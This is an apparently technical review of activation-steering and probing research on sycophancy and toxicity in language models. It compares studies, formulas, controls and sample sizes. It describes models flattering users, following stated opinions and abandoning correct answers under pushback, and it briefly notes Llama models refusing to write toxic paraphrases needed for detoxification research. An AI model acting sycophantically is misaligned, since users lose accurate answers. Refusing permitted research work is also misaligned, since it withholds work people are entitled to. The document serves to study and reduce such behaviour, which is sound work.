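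So the number of sycophancy directions can differ between models, and it also matters for reducing sycophancy. Baez and colleagues lowered the rate of opinion sycophancy in Llama to 14 per cent with a single combined vector and to 7 per cent with separate coefficients for the two vectors. These were the lowest rates they could reach without spoiling too many replies. Part of the gain may be luck, because adjusting two coefficients gives more chances to find a low number.

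Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, instead divided sycophancy by motive. They gave Gemma-2 system prompts that encourage agreement out of warmth, a desire for approval or a fear of conflict, and tested each in 948 situations involving social pressure. From layer 14 onwards, a linear probe identified the motive perfectly, whereas a language model given only the replies was 57.8 per cent accurate. However, each motive had its own system prompt, so the probe may have detected the prompt rather than the motive. When the pressure came only from the situation, probes were still 96.7 per cent accurate at layer 18, though they could have used differences in the situations' content.

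Jain and colleagues also found that all three motives share one dominant direction and differ only in smaller components. In such a model, a single direction could give a rough overall score for sycophancy, but a developer couldn't tell from that score which form had changed.

### Testing both sides of a question

Even a direction for one form of sycophancy may carry something else. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tests for this by giving Llama-3-8B-Instruct both sides of each topic in separate conversations. In one, the user says that cats are better pets than dogs, and in another, that dogs are better than cats. A model that agrees with both is following the user rather than expressing a stable preference. On factual topics, one side is false and the other true, such as "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is round", so the test also shows whether steering makes the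 model agree less with true claims.

The prompt asks the model to reply as a friend in a casual conversation. The model was sycophantic on seven of 25 topics, meaning that it agreed with each side more than 60 per cent of the time. Buchan took the average layer-8 activation just before the model disagreed, subtracted the average just before it agreed, and added twice the result to the model's activations.

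Agreement on the sycophantic topics fell by 89 per cent from a baseline of 93.2 per cent. Agreement on correct facts with a similar baseline, 95.7 per cent, fell by 14 per cent. (With baselines this close to 100, it makes little difference whether these falls are percentages or percentage points.) Buchan also reports a 20 per cent fall across all six correct facts. These include the statement that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time, which the unsteered model accepted just 55 per cent of the time. The baselines in the paper average 95.7 per cent only when this statement is left out, so the 14 per cent fall is the one to compare with the 89 per cent fall.

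A random direction, tested on some of the statements, produced a gap of only 7.3 points between the sycophantic topics and the facts, compared with 74.6 for the real vector. So the vector's uneven effect isn't just the result of disturbing the model. But the vector isn't specific to sycophancy, because it also makes the model less willing to say that the Earth is round. Testing only false statements would have missed this, since the model almost never agreed with them even without the vector.

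Buchan then checked whether the steering vector lies closer to sycophantic agreement than to factual agreement. For each kind of agreement, Buchan found the ten directions along which the activations vary most. The two sets of directions overlapped about half as much as sets from random splits of the same activations (0.15 against 0.32, on a scale from 0 to 1). Yet they captured almost equal shares of the steering vector, 31 per cent for the sycophantic set and 33 per cent for the factual set. The ratio between the shares stayed between 0.90 and 0.97 with 5, 10 or 20 directions.

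Buchan describes the distinction as readable but not writable, meaning that one can tell the two kinds of agreement apart from the activations but can't change one without the other by adding this vector. However, the evidence for "readable" may reflect a difference in subject matter, since the sycophantic topics are mostly pets, drinks and seasons, while the facts concern things like vaccines and the Moon landing. Comparing two groups of opinion topics would be a better control than random splits, which mix all the subjects together.

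A uniform push towards disagreement may also explain the unequal effects. Suppose the logit difference between agreeing and disagreeing is 3 for "tea is better than coffee" and 8 for "the Earth is round". The agreement rates are then 95 and 99.97 per cent, which 20 samples can't reliably tell apart. If steering lowers both logit differences by 5, agreement falls to 12 per cent on tea but only to 95 per cent on the Earth's shape. Buchan rules out a uniform push because the baseline rates match, but rates near 100 per cent can be similar even when the logit differences are far apart. Measuring the logits directly would show whether the push is uniform.

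Buchan also found that the lower of a topic's two agreement rates predicted how much steering would affect that topic, with a correlation of 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones. Part of the correlation is probably arithmetic, since a model that already rejects one side of a topic has less agreement to lose.

The model's agreement depended heavily on the prompt. On three of the sycophantic topics, it agreed 93 per cent of the time when told to answer as a casual friend, 5 per cent under a neutral prompt and 2 per cent when told to answer as an expert. Much of what the vector reduced may have been willingness to agree in a friendly chat. With a coefficient of 1, steering lowered agreement with three correct facts from 100 to 97 per cent under the casual prompt, but from 100 to 70 per cent under the neutral one. Each rate comes from about 30 replies, so the size of the drop is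 uncertain. A developer who tested the vector only under the prompt used to build it would have thought it much safer than it is.

### Can both results be right?

Vennemeyer and colleagues report changing sycophantic agreement with little effect on genuine agreement, while Buchan's vector reduces both. The results may be compatible, because the experiments differ in almost every important choice:

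| | Vennemeyer and colleagues | Buchan |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Sycophantic agreement against all other replies | Agreement against disagreement |
| Activation | End of the reply, across the layers | Just before the reply, layer 8 |
| Statements | Arithmetic and simple facts | Tastes, opinions, misconceptions and facts |
| Main model | Qwen3-30B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |

The most important difference is probably which examples each study contrasts. Buchan's agreeing examples combine sycophantic and correct agreement, so the subtraction doesn't favour either. They also include hardly any cases of the model accepting a plain falsehood. Vennemeyer and colleagues put genuine agreement among the negative examples, which pushes their vector away from it.

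Layer 8 of Llama's 32 may also be too early to separate the two kinds of agreement, even with a better contrast, because their directions are nearly identical in the early layers of Qwen3-30B. But Buchan found the same lack of specificity at layer 16. The choice of statements may add to the difference, since the vectors for opinion and factual sycophancy were almost perpendicular in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B.

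This reconciliation is an inference, and running both recipes on the same model and statements would test it. One could build both contrasts in Llama-3.1-8B at layers 8, 16 and 24, reading the activations at the same token, then measure logit differences on new true and false claims. If the contrast explains the difference, the vector from the first recipe should leave correct agreement intact by the middle layers, while the agree-against-disagree vector should weaken it wherever that vector has an effect. If both vectors weaken correct agreement equally, the explanation must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the model or the statements.

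Buchan proposes steering individual attention heads instead. If adding all the heads' outputs together in the residual stream blurs the two kinds of agreement, a vector applied to the right heads should be able to change one without changing the other. If the difference instead develops as the model writes its reply, steering heads at one layer should also fail.

### Vectors built for something else

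Vectors built without any examples of sycophancy can reduce it. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) took persona vectors for a skeptic, a devil's advocate and a judge from a public library and compared them with a contrastive activation addition vector built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. Each persona vector is the model's average activation while it plays a general role, minus its average activation as the default assistant. The researchers tested the vectors on two-option philosophy questions in which the user states an opinion.

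| Average change from steering | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, targeted vector | −0.88 | −1.97 |
| Logit difference, three role vectors | −0.60 | −1.93 |
| Logit difference, random vectors | −0.15 | −0.76 |
| Sycophantic answers, targeted vector | −8.9 points | −20.9 points |
| Sycophantic answers, three role vectors | −9.2 points | −13.0 points |

The random vectors in the table have the same coefficient as the role vectors. Measured by logit difference, the role vectors had 68 per cent of the targeted vector's effect in Gemma and 98 per cent in Qwen. Kelkar and colleagues emphasize these figures. Measured by the number of answers that changed, the role vectors had about 103 per cent of the targeted vector's effect in Gemma and 62 per cent in Qwen. The two measures differ because a vector can lower the logit difference without changing many answers. In Qwen,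 for example, the judge vector lowered it by 1.70, nearly as much as the targeted vector did, but reduced sycophantic answers by only 4.4 points.

Qwen is also a poor model for showing that a particular direction matters. Random vectors applied at the same coefficient as the targeted vector lowered the logit difference by an average of 1.10, more than half of the targeted vector's effect. The Gemma results are more convincing because random vectors had little effect on that model.

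None of the role vectors had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.17 with the targeted vector, so vectors that point in very different directions can have similar effects on sycophancy. A role vector that reduces sycophancy also may not measure it. Projecting a reply onto the skeptic vector would presumably measure how skeptical the reply sounds, so an honest reply that agrees with a correct user might get a bad score.

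The roles' names don't reliably predict their effects either. Adding the scientist and contrarian vectors reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen subtracting them worked best. Kelkar and colleagues left both roles out of their averages, partly for this reason. Vectors for agreeable roles, such as a peacekeeper, didn't reliably increase sycophancy.

To check whether steering made Qwen disagree indiscriminately, they gave it eight true claims and eight false ones. With the skeptic, judge or targeted vector, it gave the correct fact all 16 times. This is reassuring, but it can't rule out damage of the size Buchan found. If steering spoiled 14 per cent of replies to true claims, a test with eight of them would still show no errors 30 per cent of the time. They also didn't compare the role vectors with a persona vector built for sycophancy, so the results show only that role vectors can work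 about as well as those made with the multiple-choice recipe.

### Readable in one place, writable in another

Research on attention heads examines where in the model sycophancy can be changed. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) used path patching, which traces how much each component affects the output, to find 64 heads that strongly influence whether a model gives in when challenged. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* later compared steering at such heads with steering the residual stream.

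In Gemma-3-4B, a probe on the residual stream at layer 15 separated sycophantic from non-sycophantic examples with 99.6 per cent accuracy. The researchers then subtracted probe directions in different parts of the model and measured how often it abandoned a correct answer after the user expressed doubt:

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |
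| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Random directions in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe directions in attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |

In Gemma, probes could detect sycophancy almost perfectly from the residual stream, yet steering there had no useful effect. In Llama, steering the residual stream did no better than steering the attention heads with random directions. Steering the heads with the probe directions worked in both models, though much better in Llama. On two other sets of questions, the same settings reduced the sycophancy rate by 1 to 8 points.

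One reason for the gap may be that the probe detected the style of giving in. Sycophantic replies often begin with an apology and praise for the user's doubt. After successful steering, Gemma's reply still contained "You are absolutely correct to question me!" and an apology, followed by its original, correct answer about dinosaurs. The steering changed the answer but not the apology or praise, so a probe that relies on apologies could be very accurate and still find a direction that doesn't affect the answer.

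Reading sycophancy before the model replies is much harder. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* used activations from just after the user's pushback to predict whether Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B would abandon a correct answer. In a pilot on 13 questions, a difference-in-means direction for Qwen reached an AUROC of 0.81 on its own training examples but only 0.53 on questions left out of the calculation. With more data, the best results on left-out questions were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, well below the preset minimum of 0.70 for a usable direction. The same method reached an AUROC of 1.00 at detecting whether the prompt contained pushback, so the procedure itself worked.

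Although this null result covers only very small models and one token position, it shows that recognising sycophancy in a finished reply is different from predicting it. A direction taken from finished replies may work for scoring them, but preventing a false answer requires intervening before the model writes it.

The heads don't control only sycophancy either. Izawa and colleagues found that, in each of two models, the same three heads mattered for every persona they tried. When they increased sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, they got the best balance between the trait and coherent text by steering the residual stream just after an attention step. Steering the heads was second best.

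There is some evidence that the sycophancy directions in attention heads aren't simply the reverse of truthfulness directions. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* compared them with earlier truthfulness directions and found an average cosine similarity of −0.22. Steering towards truthfulness made Gemma more accurate but didn't stop it from abandoning correct answers under pressure.

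### Name the contrast and test what should stay the same

The label on a vector should describe the examples that produced it. Yang and colleagues, for instance, built one vector per model from multiple-choice questions about politics, philosophy and language-processing research, then used it to score training data. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from instruction tuning. A precise label for those scores would be "similarity to agreeing with a user's stated opinion". The scores may be poor measures of flattery or of abandoning a correct answer.

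The contrast also suggests what the intervention should leave alone:

| Behaviour to reduce | Useful contrast | Behaviour to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting false claims | Agreeing with false claims against agreeing with true ones | Agreement with true claims |
| Following the user's opinions | Agreeing with both sides against keeping one position | Stable positions and agreement with facts |
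| Giving in to pushback | Dropping a correct answer against keeping it | Correcting a wrong answer |
| Flattery | Exaggerated praise against neutral remarks | Accuracy and ordinary politeness |

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that factual sycophancy is partly a failure of the useful ability to change an answer in response to new information. In their tests, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus looks far less sycophantic by this measure, but it also changed its answer only 27 per cent of the time when the suggestion came from a credible source, against 98 per cent for Sonnet. In half the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, so refusing to change was often a mistake.

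Shapira and colleagues also tried to reduce sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with system prompts and activation steering. The more an intervention reduced a model's deference to users, the more it reduced the model's use of reliable sources, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two drops. A model that simply resisted all outside information would therefore score well on a test that measures only deference to users.

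A test of whether steering preserves a behaviour such as correct agreement needs a baseline with room to rise or fall, or a measure that doesn't saturate, such as the logit difference. It also needs roughly 75 independent true claims with steering and another 75 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in correct agreement from 96 to 82 per cent, about the size of Buchan's result.

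## Toxicity: finding the direction and steering away from it

Toxicity, like sycophancy, may be several different things. The word covers swearing at someone, threats, slurs and politely phrased contempt for an ethnic group. Some recent steering methods allow for this variety by changing the vector from text to text. They tend to remove more toxicity than a single fixed vector, though it is less clear that they do so because toxic text is varied.

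### How researchers measure toxicity

Finding a toxicity direction requires toxic and neutral examples. The ParaDetox dataset pairs toxic sentences with neutral rewrites by people. ToxiGen (machine-written statements about minority groups) and Implicit Hate (hate speech that works by implication) have no such pairs. For these two datasets, *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the language model Vicuna-13B to write a toxic and a polite paraphrase of each sentence. The researchers also tried Llama models, but these often refused to write the toxic version.

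Testing whether steering works requires prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations, such as the sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts. The model continues each opening, often for just 20 tokens, and an automatic scorer rates the continuation. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, and the Perspective API both give scores from 0 to 1.

Some researchers report the average toxicity score, and others report the share of texts that score above 0.5. Saglam and Kalogerias note in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) that classifying texts by this threshold matches human raters' judgements 88 per cent of the time. Two sets of texts can have the same average but different shares above the threshold. If ten continuations all score 0.4, the average is 0.4 and none counts as toxic. If four score 1 and six score 0, the average is still 0.4, but 40 per cent count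 as toxic.

Measured toxicity also depends on the scorer. In *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that unsteered Qwen2.5-7B was toxic 3.4 per cent of the time according to a classifier and 10.3 per cent according to an LLM judge. Because Perspective changes over time, Saglam and Kalogerias rescored every method they compared. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will run only until December 31, 2026. Anyone comparing new results with old Perspective scores will then have to rescore the old texts with another scorer.

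### Toxic inputs, outputs and personas

A toxicity score can describe the text a model reads, the text it writes or the character that a system prompt gives it. When a user pastes in an abusive message and asks for help reporting it, the input is toxic, but a good reply isn't. If a system prompt instead tells the model to insult people and the user asks politely about the weather, the persona is toxic even before the model replies.

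Toxicity directions capture different things depending on how they are built. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, build their direction from toxic and benign prompts, so it describes the input. Wang and colleagues use paraphrases written by another model, so their directions also describe text the steered model reads. Karny and colleagues built theirs from responses under toxic and respectful personas, and their fairly good fit for toxicity (an R² of at least 0.73) was for system prompts.

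A direction that tracks the toxicity of the input can still reduce toxic output when the task is to continue a text, because a model given half an abusive sentence tends to finish it in the same style. RealToxicityPrompts therefore can't show whether a direction tracks the toxicity of the input or the output. In a chatbot, the input can be toxic when the reply is not, so an input direction could give a bad score to a conversation in which a user reports abuse. For scoring replies, it is safer to build the direction from replies and validate it on kind replies to toxic messages.

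### One vector, with or without a gate

The simplest method subtracts the same vector everywhere. If v is the toxic-minus-neutral difference in means and λ is the steering coefficient, each activation a becomes

a′ = a − λv

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, tested this with one vector per layer, built from only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. They also added a gate, a small classifier that estimates from each token's activation how likely it is to come from toxic text. If h is that estimate, from 0 to 1, the rule becomes

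a′ = a − hλv

The test prompts came from a different dataset, Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity, and a classifier scored the continuations:

| Toxicity | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| One vector | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Same vector with a gate | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

For each method, the researchers chose the strength that gave the lowest toxicity while meeting two limits. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, could rise by at most 5 per cent. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, could fall by at most 3 per cent. Choosing strengths by their test results makes every method look slightly better than it is, but a single vector clearly removes a lot of toxicity with a modest loss in general performance.

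The gate allows stronger steering of toxic passages without disturbing the rest. It also lets the classifier detect toxicity along a different direction from v, which is used for steering. But adapting the steering to the input doesn't always help. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested three rival methods that do so, CAST, MERA and AlphaSteer. In Gemma 2 2B, these methods left toxicity at 4.6 to 14.1 per cent, all at least slightly higher than with the plain vector.

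Skifstad and colleagues adjust the strength of the push by aiming for a target projection. With u as the unit vector along the trait direction, p as the activation's current projection and p* as the target, their rule is

a′ = a + (p* − p)Ku

The matrix K accounts for how later layers will transform the change. If K leaves vectors unchanged, the projection lands exactly on the target. For example, the activation (4, 3) from earlier has a projection p of 4.8 along the direction (3, 4). To reach a target of 1, it must move 3.8 units backwards along that direction, to (1.72, −0.04). An activation whose projection is already 1 does not move.

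### Steering at chosen attention heads

Wang and colleagues steer a few attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. They rank the heads by the estimated probability that a head's output is both necessary and sufficient for toxicity, meaning that the text would be toxic with that output and not toxic without it. The estimate comes from recorded activations and depends on assumptions about what else influences the heads, so they also switched off the top 36 heads in Llama-3-8B. This reduced toxicity from 0.250 to 0.209. Switching off the 36 heads where a linear probe detected toxicity best reduced it to 0.239.

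For each chosen head, with output z, they apply

z′ = z − ασv

where v is the toxic-minus-neutral difference for that head, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along v, and α is usually 5. The table gives average Detoxify scores for Llama-3-8B with 36 heads:

| Vector and choice of heads | ToxiGen | Implicit Hate | ParaDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.250 | 0.299 | 0.475 |
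| Own vector, heads ranked by probe accuracy | 0.208 | 0.236 | 0.379 |
| Own vector, heads ranked by causal score | 0.183 | 0.214 | 0.364 |
| ToxiGen vector, heads ranked by causal score | – | 0.216 | 0.363 |

The causal ranking beat the probe ranking on all three datasets in all four main models (Llama, Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B). In Llama, fluency ratings from GPT-4o-mini, on a scale from 0 to 2, rose from 1.50 to 1.74 on ToxiGen but fell by about 0.1 on the other two datasets. Accuracy on school maths problems fell more clearly, from 51.4 to 46.7 per cent. Two of the researchers also rated outputs without knowing which method had produced them, and judged 18.4 per cent toxic with steering and 24.0 per cent without, a difference of only about three texts in 60. In the larger Vicuna-13B, steering at 18 or 36 heads barely changed toxicity, which went from 0.213 to between 0.204 and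 0.215.

The local version builds a new vector for each input x. It finds the k most similar examples and averages their toxic-minus-neutral differences, giving more weight to closer matches. It then mixes in some of the global vector for stability:

v(x) = (1 − m) × v_local(x) + m × v_global

With m at 0.25 and 256 neighbours, a mostly local mix, toxicity on ToxiGen was 0.173, against 0.183 for the global vector. Perplexity rose from 13.0 to 14.8. Smaller neighbourhoods did worse, with toxicity of 0.222 for 128 neighbours and 0.236 for 64, even though they should match the input more closely. An even mix of local and global with 256 neighbours gave 0.211, worse than both the global vector and the mostly local mix. It should have scored between them if local information helped steadily, so the gain of 0.01 may well be noise.

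Wang and colleagues also shuffled which neutral paraphrase went with which toxic one. Toxicity returned to 0.248, which they take as evidence that the matching matters. But in their printed formula, the shuffled vector is an unweighted average of differences, so reordering the neutral examples can't change it. Something else must have changed in the test, which makes the result hard to interpret.

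### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and many features seem to correspond to recognisable concepts. Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, looked for toxicity features in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They ran a list of profane and derogatory words through the autoencoder, kept the features that responded most often, and discarded irrelevant ones by hand. With v_f as the direction for feature f, they steered in three ways:

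- **Always:** a′ = a − α_f v_f at every token.
- **Per input:** the same subtraction at every token, but only if the feature is active somewhere in the input.
- **Per token:** a′ = a − Σ α_f v_f, summing only over the features active at that token.

Here α_f is the feature's highest activation in the autoencoder's training data, multiplied by a chosen strength from 0.5 to 2.5. A feature counts as active when its activation is above a tenth of that maximum.

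On 1,199 difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, constant steering at layer 5 of GPT-2 Small brought the average Detoxify score close to zero at a strength of 2. But at strengths of 1.5 and above, nearly all the text was incoherent, and Detoxify gives incoherent text a low score because it contains no insults. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues steered 18 heads in Mistral-7B on ParaDetox, toxicity fell to 0.046, but fluency fell to 0.30 out of 2.

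Per-token steering kept GPT-2's text more fluent but removed less toxicity. Steering worked better on Gemma-2-2B, where constant steering at the highest strength lowered its toxicity score to 0.11 with little change in fluency. Steering Gemma only when a feature was active worked nearly as well as constant steering, which again suggests that much of the benefit comes from steering a small share of tokens.

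### Several clusters of toxic text

Abdullaev and colleagues let the shift depend on which kind of toxic text an activation resembles. Their method, CHaRS, sorts the toxic activations into clusters with centres tᵢ and the neutral activations into clusters with centres nⱼ. It then finds the cheapest way to move the toxic clusters onto the neutral ones, where cost is squared distance. This gives a matching weight Pᵢⱼ for every pair of clusters, and the rule is

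a′ = a + λ Σ wᵢⱼ(a) × (nⱼ − tᵢ)

The weight wᵢⱼ(a) is proportional to Pᵢⱼ × exp(−‖a − tᵢ‖² / 2s²), so nearby toxic clusters count most, and s controls how quickly a cluster's influence fades with distance. The weights add up to 1. With one cluster on each side, the rule reduces to subtracting the ordinary difference in means.

Suppose that insults centre on (6, 2), slurs on (2, 6) and neutral text on (2, 2), and that half of the toxic examples are insults and half are slurs. The average toxic activation is (4, 4), so the global shift is (−2, −2), which moves a typical insult to (4, 0). The clustered shift for insults is (−4, 0), which moves it to (2, 2), the centre of neutral text.

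The team compared CHaRS with Linear-AcT, an earlier method that fits a single linear map at each layer. They used 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and a classifier:

| Measure | Method | Gemma2-2B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations | No steering | 2.93% | 4.80% | 3.43% |
| | Linear-AcT | 0.67% | 1.93% | 1.80% |
| | CHaRS | 0.53% | 1.23% | 1.03% |
| Wikipedia perplexity | No steering | 14.40 | 9.17 | 10.13 |
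| | Linear-AcT | 14.62 | 9.32 | 10.36 |
| | CHaRS | 15.06 | 9.85 | 10.61 |

The headline reduction of 43 per cent is the fall from 1.80 to 1.03 per cent in Qwen, or about eight texts in 1,000. CHaRS also did better according to the LLM judge in all three models. But it raised perplexity two to five times as much as Linear-AcT did, so it may just have steered more strongly. Comparing the methods over a range of strengths, as Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues did, would show whether CHaRS removes more toxicity for the same increase in perplexity.

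### Is toxicity one direction?

There is good evidence that the directions for different kinds of toxic text share a large component. In Llama-3-8B, the vector from ToxiGen reduced toxicity on Implicit Hate and ParaDetox almost exactly as much as those datasets' own vectors did. Transfer was less complete in Mistral-7B, where toxicity on ParaDetox fell from 0.310 to 0.280 with the ToxiGen vector and to 0.248 with ParaDetox's own. These results are hard to explain if each dataset has an entirely separate direction, but they don't prove that there is a single toxicity concept, because a vector that makes all text blander would also transfer well.

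Results with sparse autoencoders are similar. When Goyal and colleagues replaced Gemma's dictionary of 16,000 features with one of 65,000, toxicity split into narrower features, and steering with the best single one left toxicity 0.062 higher on average. Steering with the sum of the toxic features cut this gap to 0.01. The number of toxicity features therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary, but their sum can still be used as a single steering direction.

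Local and clustered methods change the size of the shift as well as its direction, so their gains are weaker evidence for separate directions than they seem. In the example with insults and slurs, the clustered shifts have length 4, while the global shift has length 2.8 because the differences partly cancel. At the same coefficient, the clustered method therefore moves activations 40 per cent further. Both the local vectors and CHaRS increased perplexity, as a larger shift would.

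Clustering may also give a cleaner contrast. Activations probably cluster by subject, since subject is one of the main ways texts differ. If CHaRS matches toxic text about immigration with neutral text about immigration, subtracting their activations removes the subject and leaves a purer toxicity vector. The improvement would then come from better matching, even if toxicity had the same direction in every cluster.

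Adding the gate to a fixed vector, without any new direction, cut the remaining toxicity by 23 to 37 per cent, close to what CHaRS gained over Linear-AcT. The experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but an input-dependent method clearly doesn't need several toxicity directions to beat a fixed one.

To test whether one direction is enough for steering, researchers could build a separate vector for each kind of toxicity from examples matched by subject, rescale the vectors to the same length, and try each one on the other kinds. If the slur vector reduces insults as much as the insult vector does, one direction is enough.

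The global toxicity direction might still not be enough for measurement. If 95 per cent of the toxic examples in the illustration are insults and 5 per cent are slurs, the direction is (3.8, 0.2). Moving from neutral text to an insult then raises the projection by 4.0, but moving the same distance to a slur raises it by only 0.2, so a chatbot that used slurs would look almost harmless. A separate AUROC for each kind of toxicity would reveal the problem, but a single AUROC over the whole test set would hide it if slurs were as rare there as in the illustration.

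### Words and intent

Like a word list, a classifier can flag offensive words even when the intent isn't offensive. It can also miss hostility without swearing, as in "People like you should never have been let in". If the scorer relies on vocabulary, a vector that removes swearing will appear to remove hostility. An example from Wang and colleagues shows how the two can differ. The unsteered model calls someone trash and says nobody likes them. The steered model tells the same person that their behaviour is pushing people away, which is more civil but makes much the same point.

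The risk is greatest when the direction and the test both depend on vocabulary. Goyal and colleagues found their features with a list of profanities, and they acknowledge that their definition of toxicity is narrow. They also checked Detoxify against Perspective and found a correlation of 0.91. This supports their choice of classifier, but Detoxify was trained on data from competitions run by Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, so both may miss the same kinds of toxicity.

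Goyal and colleagues also asked an instruction-tuned Gemma about the history of swear words and the harm that slurs do. With per-token steering, the model still answered correctly, but some of the offensive words came out censored or garbled. The researchers regard this as ideal. It also shows that the steering alters offensive words even when the model is explaining why they are harmful, which would be a nuisance for a teacher or a content moderator.

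To test whether a direction measures hostility or swearing, one can write four sets of replies: hostile and friendly, each with and without swearing. Hostile replies without swearing should score higher on a hostility direction than friendly replies with swearing. If they score lower, "profanity" would be a better label for the direction.

### When there is little toxicity to remove

Safety-trained chatbots rarely write toxic text in response to ordinary prompts, so their toxicity scores have almost no room to fall. This floor effect makes it hard to show that steering reduces toxicity, which is why Saglam and Kalogerias test models without safety training. The floor effect also makes relative reductions unstable. In the CHaRS results for Qwen, the rates correspond to about 18 and 10 toxic texts per 1,000, a gap that could easily arise by chance in a single run.

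If steering cuts the rate of toxic replies from 20 to 10 per cent, a test needs about 200 replies with steering and 200 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. If steering cuts the rate from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent, the test needs about 47,000 of each.

A low toxicity score may mean that the model has no tendency to write abuse, that the prompts didn't provoke it, or that the model refused. Telling these apart matters for predicting how a chatbot will behave under a hostile system prompt. More provocative prompts can raise the score enough to measure a reduction from steering. On difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, even the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B averaged 0.31, and steering at layer 20 lowered this to 0.12.

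A researcher can also adapt the logit difference, which has no lower limit, to whole replies. They can write an abusive and a civil answer to the same question, then compare the difference in the answers' log probabilities with and without steering.

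## Putting sycophancy and toxicity scores on a common scale

A chatbot's reply with a projection of 6 onto the sycophancy direction and 2 onto the toxicity direction is not necessarily more sycophantic than toxic, because the two projections can have different zero points and typical ranges. Several methods are meant to put the two scores on a common scale, but they can give different results for which trait is stronger.

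### Why equal projections can mean different things

Let u be a trait direction of length 1, so that the projection of an activation a is s = u · a. Take a population of texts whose activations have the average m and the covariance matrix C, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. Then

average projection = u · m

variance of the projection = uᵀ C u

The mean and spread of the projections both depend on the direction u. Suppose activations have two entries, with means of 5 and −2 and standard deviations of 2 and 1. If the sycophancy direction is (1, 0) and the toxicity direction is (0, 1), sycophancy projections have the first entry's mean and standard deviation, and toxicity projections have the second's, even though both directions have length 1. A projection of 2 is therefore 1.5 standard deviations below the mean for sycophancy but 4 above it for toxicity.

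The zero point is arbitrary too. A difference in means removes whatever the positive and negative examples have in common. If we add the same vector to every activation, the trait direction stays the same, but every projection onto it shifts by the same amount. So we have no reason to expect neutral text to project to zero.

Karny and colleagues ran into this problem even after dividing by each trait vector's length. They also treat a positive score as a sign of the trait and a negative score as a sign of its opposite, which works only if zero is neutral. If honest replies average 2 on the sycophancy direction and sycophantic ones average 10, a typical honest reply would count as slightly sycophantic.

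### Dividing by a length

It isn't clear whether Karny and colleagues divided by the trait vector's length once or twice. Their formula, a · b / ‖b‖, divides once. In the next paragraph, they write that they "then normalized s by the magnitude of the persona vector", which could restate the formula or describe a second division. For the activation a = (8, 6) and the trait vector b = (3, 4), dividing once gives 48 / 5 = 9.6, and dividing twice gives 48 / 25 = 1.92.

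An extra division by ‖b‖ wouldn't change the final scores or the R² values. It cancels from the final scores because the paper later divides each score by an extreme score for the same trait. It would matter only to someone trying to reproduce the raw scores.

Another option is cosine similarity, which also divides by the length of the activation. It needs no extra data and helps when activations differ in length between tokens or layers. But it can't fix a comparison between two traits in the same activation, because it divides both scores by the same number. If the activation has length 20, projections of 6 and 2 become 0.3 and 0.1, and the first is still three times the second.

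In *LITERARYBIGFIVE*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) use the activations of Llama 2-7B-Chat to place books on five axes of literary style, such as narrativity and emotionality. Their raw scores are already cosine similarities, averaged over passages and layers, but the axes had different ranges, so they had to rescale each one before comparing them.

### Dividing by an extreme

To make their traits comparable, Karny and colleagues divided each score by the most extreme score they could produce. For each trait, Claude Haiku wrote 25 system prompts meant to express the trait as strongly as possible and 25 meant to express its opposite, with one to five sentences each. If s_max and s_min are the highest and lowest scores from these prompts, the rescaled score is

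s / s_max when s is positive, and s / |s_min| when s is negative

Their interface shows the result under one of two labels. A score of 0.3 on the empathy scale appears as 0.3 for "empathetic" and 0 for "unempathetic", while −0.3 appears as 0 for "empathetic" and 0.3 for "unempathetic".

This method does not move the zero point. If even the most honest prompts project above zero, every prompt will look at least slightly sycophantic, and no prompt will get an "honest" score. Scores above and below zero can also be scaled differently. If the highest projection is 12 and the lowest is −3, a move from 0 to 3 changes the rescaled score by 0.25, but a move from 0 to −3 changes it by 1.

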